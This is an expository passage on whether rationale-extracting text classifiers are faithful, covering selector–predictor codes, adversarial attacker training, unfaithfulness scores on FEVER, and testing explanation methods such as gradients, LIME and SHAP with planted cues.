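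A tester can use the same idea on a finished model by training a new classifier on the dropped words. On short descriptions of a beer's appearance, such a classifier scored 85.8% on the words that the label-aware selector had dropped, compared with 83.1% on the words left after a random selection of similar length. The selector had left behind slightly more information about the label than a random selection would. The 85.8% would mean little without this comparison, because redundant evidence also makes dropped text informative.

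Redundancy is a problem for the remedy too. If the selector kept only the count sentence for the Crawford claim, the complement predictor could still use the divorce sentence, so training would penalise the selector for giving only one good reason. The remedy also doesn't rule out a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could keep all the relevant text and add the first word or two as a signal. The complement predictor would find nothing useful in the remaining text, and readers would see an excellent rationale, even though the predictor used only the signal.

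### Looking for the label in the pattern of selection

Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether real selections reveal the label in ways that readers would not notice. They recorded which positions each selector kept, discarded the words, and trained a small network to predict the model's decision from the positions alone. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the network was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' design and 54.2% for Jain and colleagues' design, which trains its parts separately. On news articles with four possible topics, the figures were 41.4% and 35.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

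In a second test, they counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the selected text. On the news articles, these counts predicted the decisions of Lei and colleagues' design 46.8% of the time. The same counts from the full articles predicted them 41.4% of the time, so selection made the decisions easier to predict from trivial features.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used such signals. The patterns could have other causes, such as reviewers stating praise and criticism in different places. A list with one entry per word also reveals the length of the text. A more direct test would be to put neutral words in the kept positions and check whether the predictor still returned its original label.

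A selector's choices can be hard to understand even when it isn't using them as a code to pass the label to the predictor. Zheng and colleagues trained two models on film-review sentences and replaced one word at a time with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". When the label stayed the same, the selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Some changes may have been harmless switches between equally good words.

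The researchers then showed graduate students ten of a model's decisions and asked them to match selections to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, about the number expected from guessing. Zhang, Kong and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* that inserting short strings of words could change what a model selected while leaving nearly all its labels unchanged.

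### How selection can create a correlation

A selector can also mislead its predictor when the dataset contains no shortcut. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* with beer reviews labelled by whether the writer liked the aroma. They used a version of the data from which earlier researchers had removed known spurious correlations.

Researchers trained a selector to keep about a tenth of each review but did not reward it for helping the predictor, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, but this accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The researchers concluded that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless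 patterns.

The 58% may understate what the fragments contain, because a predictor trained on full reviews had never seen such broken text. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on random tenths of beer reviews scored 65.7% on new reviews, which is still far below 95%, though it was predicting appearance instead of aroma. Most of the difference is probably due to overfitting, in which a network memorises accidental patterns in its training examples. Overfitting is more harmful here than in an ordinary classifier because the selector learns from the predictor's successes.

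Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and every one contains full stops and commas. A full stop then reveals nothing about the label:

P(positive | review contains a full stop) = 100/200 = 0.5

Early in training, the selector happens to keep a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. Among the selected texts, the full stop has become a clue:

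P(positive | selector kept a full stop) = 60/100 = 0.6

The predictor learns to treat full stops as slightly positive. The selector can then lower the loss by selecting full stops in more of the positive reviews and fewer of the negative ones, perhaps 95 and 5. This raises the probability that a selected full stop comes from a positive review to 0.95, although the reviews themselves have not changed. Liu and colleagues show a real positive review from which the selector kept only a full stop, though they describe the example as cherry-picked.

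### An attacker that exposes the code

To detect such patterns, Liu and colleagues add a second selector, the attacker, which learns to pick text that makes the predictor return the wrong label while the predictor stays fixed. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker only has to pick a full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on real praise, there will be little for the attacker to pick in a thoroughly negative review. Frequent success by the attacker suggests that the predictor has learned a code, in which text such as a full stop stands for a label regardless of its meaning.

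The researchers also use the attacker during training. In alternate steps, they update the attacker and then the main model, whose loss for two labels becomes

loss = H(Y, predictor(selected text)) + H([0.5, 0.5], predictor(attacker's text))

H is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far predicted probabilities are from a target. The first term is the ordinary prediction error. The second trains the predictor to give both labels equal probability when given the attacker's text, so the full stop is no longer a useful signal. The second term trains only the predictor, but keeping full stops then does less to lower the selector's prediction error.

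Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, so the attacker may pick a genuine opinion that conflicts with the label. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor can still learn the right meaning. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews that contain a certain positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews that contain it. If both selectors always pick the phrase when they can, the predictor's probability of "positive" settles at

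1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

This is at least 0.75 whenever the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. The predictor will be less confident than it could have been, but it will still predict the correct label.

Adding the attacker improved agreement with human-marked rationales on all six text datasets. The table gives F1 scores for small recurrent networks that kept about a tenth of each review. FR, an earlier remedy for degeneration, has the selector and predictor share a text encoder.

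| Reviews | Standard | Standard with attacker | FR | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

The largest gains on beer reviews were 9.0 points over the standard model and 6.9 over FR. The 13.6-point gain on hotel service is less certain because the researchers copied the no-attacker hotel scores from the paper that introduced FR. They also ran each text experiment from a single random start, so some smaller differences may be noise.

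The attacker's success rate is a better indicator of faithfulness than F1. On beer reviews, the rate was high against the standard model but only about 50% after the new training, so the attacker could no longer reliably push the predictor towards the wrong label. But the predictor had trained against this kind of attacker, and it might still use a code that a different kind of attacker would find.

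Larger pretrained models don't solve the problem. FR plus the attacker scored 33.6 on beer appearance with BERT, compared with 57.7 with much smaller recurrent networks. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, counted how often a BERT model in the standard design got the label right from mostly meaningless words. It did so in 12.4% of beer reviews, keeping no more than a fifth of the human-marked words while at least half of its selection was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. Lowering the threshold for such words from half to 30% of the selection raised the failure rate to 47.7%, though many ordinary English phrases would also meet the 30% threshold.

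Yuan and colleagues report fewer failures with a recurrent network than with BERT. They blame BERT's final layers, which mix so much context into each word's representation that the words become hard to tell apart. Their method uses the earlier layers to select text and the later ones to predict, discarding irrelevant words along the way. It raised F1 by up to 17 points over earlier methods with pretrained models. BERT's strength as a classifier may be another cause, since a selector can pass the label to the predictor only if it can predict the label itself.

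### Hiding the claim from the predictor

Fact checking allows a more decisive experiment, because checking a claim requires knowing what it is. In *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Holvoet (2025) ran such an experiment on the two-label version of FEVER, with BERT models as both selector and predictor. The selector chose words from the claim as well as the document, so the predictor saw the claim only if the selector kept it.

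Holvoet then added a penalty equal to the number of claim words that the selector kept. The trained selectors kept no claim words, but the best models still labelled 80% of test claims correctly when they kept a tenth of the input and 78% when they kept a fifth. An ordinary BERT model that read the whole document without the claim scored 56%, on a test set with almost equal numbers of each label. The predictor had no claim to compare with the document, so most of the extra accuracy must have come through the selector, which had read both.

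One rationale consisted of ten words, six of them "papua" and the others variants of "indonesia" and "guinea". The predictor used these words to correctly return SUPPORTS for a claim about the province of Papua. Holvoet looked for the code in the selected words but couldn't find it.

To measure the effect, Holvoet compares the jointly trained predictor with an independent predictor, an ordinary BERT model trained on full inputs. Both receive the same selected text:

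unfaithfulness = accuracy of the joint predictor − accuracy of the independent predictor

For the best penalised model, this was 0.82 − 0.49 = 0.33 on the validation claims. The 0.82 differs from the 80% above because the 80% is a test score. The table gives results for models that kept a tenth of the input. Its first four columns of figures describe the run with the best validation accuracy, and the last averages five or seven runs.

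| Training | Joint predictor | Independent predictor | Unfaithfulness | Share of claim kept | Average unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 90% | 0.21 |
| Penalty for keeping the claim | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.25 |
| Corrective loss | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 80% | 0.08 |

The average of 0.21 for standard training is more worrying than the 0.33, because no penalty pushed those models into using a code. Holvoet changed only the random start between the standard runs, yet the selector kept anywhere from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some models that kept 2% to 4% were still right on 75% to 77% of test claims. A developer who trained only one model and got the run in the first row would have missed this.

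The corrective loss adds the average squared difference between the two predictors' raw scores for the same selected text:

corrective loss = (1/n) × Σ (joint predictor's score − independent predictor's score)²

The independent predictor stays fixed. A private code now raises the joint model's loss, because the independent predictor cannot use it. Average unfaithfulness fell to 0.08 when a tenth of the input was selected and from 0.11 to 0.03 when a fifth was, while accuracy stayed about the same. But the loss directly penalizes the gap that the score measures, so a fair test would use a new independent predictor that was not used in training.

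### What an independent predictor can miss

A gap between the predictors doesn't always indicate a code. The independent predictor learned from full claims and documents, so it may fail on disconnected words just because they are unfamiliar. Its score of 0.49 on the penalised model's text is no better than guessing, which fits either explanation. The comparison with the document-only model is stronger evidence for a code because it doesn't depend on how the independent predictor handles fragments.

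A new predictor trained on the selector's own output would get used to fragments, but it could also learn the selector's code. A tester could instead train it on random fragments or gold rationales, or combine the selector from one run with the predictor from another. The predictor from the other run is already used to fragments, and Holvoet expects separately trained pairs to develop different codes.

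The score can also be low when the rationale is misleading. For the false claim "Wish Upon did not star Ryan Phillipe", a model without the penalty kept "did not star Ryan Phillipe" and nothing from the document that would refute it. An independent predictor might well return REFUTES too, since "did not" is the strongest shortcut in FEVER. Both predictors would then reach the correct label through the same shortcut, and unfaithfulness would be 0. The corrective loss doesn't address this, and may make it worse by encouraging the selector to keep more of the claim. The evaluator should therefore also run the independent predictor on the claim alone.

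Holvoet tested only one select-then-predict design. A smaller check on MultiRC gave much weaker results. With the question and answer hidden, the best models scored 58% and 60% on the validation set, and unfaithfulness was 0.03 and 0.08. Always choosing the more common label scores about 57% on the MultiRC test set, so these figures are poor evidence of a code.

### Labelling every sentence separately

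Glockner and colleagues avoid the private code by using the same network to choose the sentence and assign the label. They form candidates by pairing the claim with each sentence of the document, and add one candidate that contains only the claim. BERT scores every label for each candidate separately, and the highest score is the candidate's confidence, cᵢ. The candidate with the highest confidence becomes the rationale, and its highest-scoring label becomes the answer.

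Since the network labels each sentence without seeing the others or knowing whether it will be chosen, the choice cannot give the network any information. Other sentences can still affect the result if the network labels them more confidently. If an editor removes the count sentence, the system may choose the divorce sentence instead, and it will report the change.

Nobody tells the network which sentence is right. For each candidate, training calculates an ordinary prediction loss lᵢ and a weight that depends on confidence:

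wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ)

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × lᵢ

The weights add up to 1, so the network can't reduce the loss by being unconfident about everything. It has to put its confidence where it can predict the label. The setting τ controls how strongly the best candidate dominates. Here is an invented example for the Crawford claim with τ = 1, leaving out the other candidates:

| Sentence | Score for SUPPORTS | Score for REFUTES | Loss | Weight |
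|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.876 |
| Divorce | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.119 |
| Children | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.006 |

The total loss is about 0.07, compared with 0.25 if all three sentences counted equally. The network can remain uncertain about the children, but once it can label the claim from either the count sentence or the divorce sentence, training does not push it to prefer the count sentence.

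Without any training on gold rationales, these models labelled 90.1% of FEVER claims correctly, almost the same as the 90.2% of an ordinary BERT model that read the whole document. But they got both the label right and selected a complete gold rationale for only 72.2% of claims, so they labelled the other 17.9% correctly from text that did not contain a complete gold rationale.

Some of that gap must come from shortcuts. Every candidate includes the claim, so a word such as "never" in the claim can push all of them towards REFUTES. The network may then choose a sentence for reasons unrelated to evidence. Glockner and colleagues found that many of the sentences their model rejected had scored almost as high as the ones it chose. That could happen if the claim's wording alone determined the predicted label, or if several sentences supported the label equally well.

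Another part comes from valid evidence that FEVER's annotators missed. Claims that need several sentences explain very little, because they make up only 1.3% of the training set. Counting partly recovered gold sets as correct raises the 72.2% by just one percentage point.

The 72.2% therefore doesn't measure how often the model used valid evidence to reach the correct label, because it leaves out valid unmarked evidence and includes cases where the model chose the gold sentence but got the label from the claim. An evaluator could have people judge a sample of the unmarked sentences. If 40% of them proved valid, the share of claims with both a correct label and valid evidence would rise to about 79%. For the claims where the chosen sentence is valid evidence, the evaluator could then reverse that sentence's meaning and check whether the model's label changes.

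The method failed on the Movies dataset, where accuracy averaged 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for ordinary BERT. The models recognised 93% of the negative reviews in the development set but only 32% of the positive ones. Training gives every sentence the label of the whole review, so a sentence praising the actors can be labelled negative. The network then either learns to classify praise as negative or becomes less confident about clear praise, and both make positive reviews harder to recognise. The dataset is also small, with 1,600 training reviews. FEVER suits the method better because a document usually contains evidence for only one label.

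Reading sentences in isolation can cause errors even in fact checking. The divorce sentence begins "Her first three marriages", and the network cannot determine who "her" refers to. In a document about two actresses, it might select a sentence about the wrong one. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing users the chosen sentence in its original context, so they can notice such a mistake.

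## Testing explanation methods with planted cues

For most predictions, nobody knows which text the model used, so an explanation can't be checked against a known answer. Developers can create a known answer by planting a cue in the training data. For example, they could add the invented word "vexol" to some documents and "tarnid" to others, then label the first group SUPPORTS and the second REFUTES, regardless of their content. If the model later labels the Crawford claim because "vexol" appears in the sentence about her children, a faithful explanation method should report that sentence, even if the count sentence looks more convincing.

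Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a procedure for doing this with text classifiers:

1. Choose the kind of cue that the explanation method should be able to find.
2. Copy random examples, insert the cue and let it determine the label. Build a test set in the same way, with the cue in every example.
3. Train one model on the original and added examples together, and a control model of the same design on the original examples only.
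4. Run both models on the cue test set. The first should score close to 100% and the control no better than chance.
5. Have each explanation method rank the words by their importance to the first model.
6. Check whether the cue comes at the top of the ranking.

The control is there to rule out other explanations for the score. If the control beat chance, something besides the cue would be predicting the labels, and the first model might be using that instead. The two models should also do about equally well on ordinary examples.

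### How the best method changed with the model and the cue

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of cue. In the first, a single invented word indicated the label. In the second, that word indicated the label only if another special word appeared in the same text. In the third, two words always appeared together and their order determined the label. The last two imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little alone. The researchers also added single words from these two-word cues to ordinary examples, so that one of these words alone did not identify a planted example.

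They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Every model with a planted cue scored at least 99.7% on the cue tests, and the controls scored 50%.

The table shows the share of cue words that each method ranked at the top in short film-review texts. The top means the highest-ranked word for a one-word cue and the two highest-ranked words for a two-word cue.

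| Model | Method | One word | Word plus context word | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
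| BERT | LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is the size of a word's gradient. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank input, here a placeholder word, to the real one.

Gradient length was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half the words in the two-word cues for the LSTM. On the toxic comments, a reader would have had to go an average of 13 to 26 words down the LSTM's ranking to find both cue words. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking its length lowered the score to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancelled out.

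Other tests, with other models and implementations, favoured different methods. DeYoung and colleagues' deletion tests favoured LIME, and Zaman and Belinkov's comparison across languages favoured gradient × input. A developer who chose gradient × input for BERT because of that comparison could have missed an easy shortcut the model had learned. Each figure in the table comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

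### When the model doesn't need the planted cue

A cue that predicts the label perfectly isn't necessarily the right explanation if the model can also get the label from something else. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label, and treated the background as the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on that dataset and found that it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. Since the animal alone was enough, an explanation that highlighted the dog could have been correct.

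They raised a similar objection to an earlier benchmark, Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which had reported that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. The test relied on a planted object mattering to a model that classified scenes, but the model could have used the scene alone.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to weaken the original evidence before planting anything. With two labels, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

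max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the new label can't be predicted from the original text, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the cue. Bastings and colleagues choose the labels of their added examples at random, which has the same effect.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to beer reviews by assigning random labels, then changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a recurrent network with attention, which reached over 97% accuracy. Over 11 training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average. Attention was therefore a poor guide to the only words that predicted the label. However, the network mixes context into each word's representation before applying attention, so a neighbouring word's representation may carry information about an article.

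Select-then-predict models did much better. Zhou and colleagues tested Lei and colleagues' design and a later version trained differently, allowing the models to select 7% to 15% of the words. Nearly all the rationales were close to ideal, but one model tended to select the first few words of a review along with some articles.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of the review matched the label, while those in the other half all became "a" or "the" at random. The models still selected almost only articles, but they included some uninformative ones and left out some informative ones, especially in Lei and colleagues' design. A reader would wrongly conclude that the uninformative articles had influenced the label. The omissions are less serious because the planted evidence was highly redundant, and one informative article was enough to determine the label.

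The method also allows for cues that compete with real evidence, as natural shortcuts usually do. Suppose r = 0.8 and the model is nearly perfect. With no other information, the cue raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. When added to the original evidence, it raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1, a gain of at least 0.2. The average gain is therefore at least 0.35, or 70% of the total improvement of 0.5. This average is the cue's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit. In general, the cue should receive a fraction of at least 1.5 − r of the credit.

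Zhou and colleagues checked this with photographs of birds. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave less credit to a planted watermark as r rose, as it should have. But it showed no such trend for other planted changes, such as blurring, and most other methods didn't show it for any planted change.

### Shortcuts that the user did not suspect

In these tests, the person checking the explanation knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help someone who has no particular shortcut in mind. They used only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs), and the planted cues were a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

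They first measured reliance directly by adding the cue to images that the model had not assigned to the cue's class. A model counted as using the shortcut if adding the cue changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A clean model had to do this less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then compared the highlighted pixels with an ideal map that marked only the cue, using a visual similarity score where 1 means identical. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four gradient-based methods for images that contained the cue.

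| Images | Model using the tag | Clean model, tag present | Model using the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.13–0.31 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 | 0.29–0.35 |

The methods highlighted a known, visible tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for clean models that did not use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map more for the clean model (0.76) than for the model that relied on the tag (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which of the two models was defective. These scores measure similarity, so they do not show how often a person would have raised a false alarm. Part of the similarity may also come from large areas that are blank in both maps.

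To imitate a user who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues applied the explanation methods to images without it and compared the maps from clean and defective models. The maps did differ, with similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a user with one model has no clean version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image cannot point to a tag. These limits are a stronger reason than the similarity scores to expect an unknown shortcut to go unnoticed. Likewise, in fact checking, a user could discover "vexol" only by inspecting a document that contained it.

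The user study tested the same problem with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
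|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the defective model. Concept scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as a hospital tag, so someone must already have thought of the tag. People who saw highlighted pixels without a warning gave the clean model a 4 and the defective one a 3, which is closer to indecision than to rejection. The influential training images lowered confidence in both models, which doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

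### Planting redundant evidence

Redundancy needs its own test, as two requests to a virtual assistant show. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. One model assigned a Portuguese question about the time difference between California and New York to the correct intent with a probability of 0.997. The word "horária" alone accounted for 0.995 of that. A request for notifications about calendar events received its label with a probability of 0.9999, and removing any single word barely changed the result.

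Brom planted five invented words in Portuguese training data to create three kinds of evidence. One word alone determined an intent (unique evidence), either of two others determined a second intent (redundant evidence), and the remaining two determined a third only when they appeared together (synergic evidence). Laya, a text encoder with 322 million parameters, learned all three rules in each of three training runs.

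Brom then ran the model on every combination of words, or of short spans in longer requests, and calculated the interaction between the planted words in log-odds. Unlike the interaction calculated for the Crawford sentences, this one removes all the surrounding text. Let m₁ and m₂ be the effects of adding each word to an empty input, and m₁₂ their interaction. Brom counts a pair as redundant if

m₁₂ ≤ −½ × min(m₁, m₂)

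For the either-or model of the Crawford claim, the cut-off is about −1.5, so its interaction of −2.9 counts as redundant.

All the redundant test items met this condition, but only 35% to 38% of the unique items and 3% to 6% of the synergic items showed the pattern expected for their type. The unique word pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer could not separate its effect from its interactions. The synergic words also had an effect alone, although the planted rule implied they would have none. Each one typically raised the log-odds by 2.4, which multiplies the odds by about 11, while their joint effect was about 17. Brom therefore kept the planted answer only for redundant evidence.

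Brom doesn't report how often the measure mistook the other two types for redundant evidence, and the measure's failures with those types don't mean that it did. The result therefore shows that the formula detects planted redundancy, but not how reliable a positive result is.

Brom also compared several methods on the redundant cue after rounding the model's probabilities to two decimals, as some commercial services do. The scores are F1 averaged over four possible answers: unique, redundant, synergic and none.

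| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Removal effect compared with addition effect | 0.773 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction between two words over many combinations of the surrounding words. It did better than Brom's exact interaction terms, which scored 0.632 even with unrounded probabilities. HEDGE, an existing method, builds an explanation from progressively smaller phrases. The third method, which is simple enough for almost any tester to use, compares the effect of adding a word to an empty input with the effect of removing it from the full input. If adding the word has a large effect but removing it has a small one, something else in the text probably supplies the same evidence.

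*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of redundancy test, measuring whether explanations stay consistent when one feature is nearly a copy of another. This tests only stability, so a method could pass by returning the same useless explanation every time.

### What a pass shows

Planted-cue tests are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method can't find one invented word that completely determines the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cues. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis. Developers train a model that must use a known feature, then check that their chosen method finds it.

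A pass is much weaker evidence, because planted cues are usually strong and easy to see. "Vexol" would predict its label every time, whereas a natural shortcut such as "did not" in FEVER claims has exceptions and competes with the evidence in the document. *AttributionLab* (2023), a framework that tests methods with fully synthetic data, has the same limit and acknowledges that its settings may look primitive next to real datasets. A method that found single-word planted cues perfectly could also still miss one word of a pair.

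Most of these tests also plant only one cue at a time, so a method based on single deletions can pass them and still fail on the Crawford document. A highlighted passage cannot show a cue that consists of something missing. Zhou and colleagues found that methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even when the absence determined the label.

The test also evaluates the method only on the model that the tester retrained. Someone who can only query a finished model can test the method on a similar one, but Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT and the LSTM show that findings can transfer poorly between models.

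### How to plant a redundant pair

A tester can adapt these methods to redundant evidence in any two-label dataset. For fact checking, the steps could be as follows:

1. Invent five words that do not occur in the data. A₁ and B₁ stand for SUPPORTS, A₀ and B₀ stand for REFUTES, and N means nothing.
2. Copy random training examples, about a fifth as many as the dataset contains, and assign their labels by coin toss. Insert the matching A word into a third of the copies, the matching B word into another third, and both into the rest. Put each word in a different, randomly chosen sentence.
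3. Insert N into random examples of both labels, including ordinary ones, so that an unfamiliar word alone does not identify a planted example.
4. Train several models from different random starts, along with control models that never receive the A and B words.
5. Test all the models on new documents with coin-toss labels. Accuracy should be close to 100% with A alone, B alone or both, and about 50% with neither. The controls should score about 50% throughout.
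6. Run the explanation methods on documents that contain both words, and record how often each one reports A, B, both or neither.

The fifth step confirms that each word is enough on its own, but it doesn't show which one the model uses when both are present. To create cases where the answer is known, the tester can train more models on the same documents with different rules, then explain each model's predictions on a shared set of test inputs in which A and B agree.

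| Rule in the planted training examples | Correct explanation when A and B agree |
|---|---|
| A determines the label and B is random | A |
| B determines the label and A is random | B |
| Either word determines the label, and they always agree | A and B as alternatives |
| B determines the label even if A disagrees, and A counts only if B is missing | B, with A as a backup |

The tester should confirm each rule by changing the words separately. In the last model, for example, replacing A₁ with A₀ should not change the label while B₁ is present, but replacing B₁ with B₀ should. Deleting one word at a time can give the right answer only for the first two models. If a method returns the same explanation for all four models, it is probably reacting to unusual words rather than to how the model uses them.

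The tester should count false alarms separately by running the methods on the control models and recording how often A, B or N comes first. If a method claims to detect redundancy, the tester should also run it on documents with one decisive word, and on others with two words that are decisive only together, to measure how often it wrongly reports interchangeable evidence. Even if a method produces no false alarms in 300 documents, its true rate could still be about 1%.

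Finally, the tester can make the cues more like natural shortcuts by matching them to the label in only 80% or 90% of the planted examples. The model may then ignore the cues in some documents, so the tester should replace both words with their opposites and score the explanation only where the model's prediction changes. Replacing just one would leave the other to support the original prediction.

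## Training the model so that the reported sentence decides the label

When a rationale fails these tests, developers can train the model on human-marked rationales, add training examples in which the evidence changes, or change the rule for selecting text. They can also train a single network to label the text and explain its label. Some of these methods reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts but still lead it to report only one of the two proofs in the Crawford document.

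### Training on human-marked sentences

Glockner and colleagues also trained a version of their sentence-by-sentence model on gold rationales, with an extra loss that raised a gold sentence's score for the correct label and lowered the highest score of every other sentence. The table compares the two versions' 2020 results on FEVER:

| | Labels only | Labels and gold sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 90.1% | 90.7% |
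| Correct label and a complete gold rationale | 72.2% | 83.9% |
| F1 on Schuster and colleagues' rewritten pairs | 65.1 | 67.8 |

The models chose gold sentences much more often, but they hardly improved on the pairs where the claim's wording doesn't help predict the label. The gain of 2.7 points is smaller than the standard deviation across the supervised training runs (3.7), so it may be due to chance.

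Glockner and colleagues had expected more from this training. A supervised network must give the same claim a high score with one sentence and a low score with another, so it can't rely on the claim alone. But it can still choose the label from the claim and use the sentence only to decide whether to be confident in that label.

Suppose a network computes each label score by adding a number from the sentence to a number from the claim. A sentence about marriage contributes 5 to both label scores, and any other sentence contributes −5. The word "never" in the claim adds 2 to REFUTES and subtracts 2 from SUPPORTS. For the claim "Joan Crawford never married", the count sentence scores 7 for REFUTES and 3 for SUPPORTS, while the sentence about her children scores −3 and −7. These scores satisfy the extra loss, and the network reports the right sentence. If an editor changes the count sentence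 to "Crawford never married", the scores stay the same, so the network still returns REFUTES even though the sentence now supports the claim.

On MultiRC, too, supervision helped the model select better sentences but did not clearly improve how it used them. Among answers that the best model correctly labelled False, the chosen sentence belonged to the gold rationale 36.2% of the time without supervision and 80.3% with it. Average label F1 rose only from 65.2 to 67.4, which is within the normal variation between runs. Supervision mostly taught the model to display a relevant sentence beside a label that it could already predict without one.

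Supervision is still useful where a model can't find suitable evidence by itself. It raised accuracy on film reviews from 60.6% to 85.8%, and it helped on FEVER when there was little training data. However, human marking is expensive, and Glockner and colleagues consider unsupervised rationales more trustworthy because the model selects them only for how well they help it predict the label.

Incomplete marking is a particular problem when evidence is redundant. If annotators marked both marriage sentences, the extra loss raises both scores. If they marked only the count sentence, the loss lowers the score of the divorce sentence, which trains the network to reject a valid proof.

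### Adding examples in which the evidence changes

Developers can make the label depend on the evidence by keeping the claim and changing the document. For example, they can remove the evidence and label the claim as impossible to settle, in line with Glockner and colleagues' advice to include unanswerable questions.

Developers can also write pairs in which the same claim is true according to one document and false according to another, as in Schuster and colleagues' test set. Suppose a model sees only the claim and gives REFUTES a probability q. Its average loss on such a pair is

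−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

The lowest possible value is 0.69, at q = 0.5, so the model can't do better than guessing without reading the document.

With redundant evidence, the new examples have to cover each proof separately. For the Crawford claim, a full group would look like this:

| What the document contains | Label |
|---|---|
| Both marriage sentences | SUPPORTS |
| Only the count sentence | SUPPORTS |
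| Only the divorce sentence | SUPPORTS |
| Neither | Cannot tell |
| Both, rewritten to describe two marriages | REFUTES |

By contrast, the shortened copies that Hase and colleagues added to training kept the original label no matter what was missing. A model that fits all five rows can use either proof and needs at least one, but it could still be the backup model rather than the either-or model.

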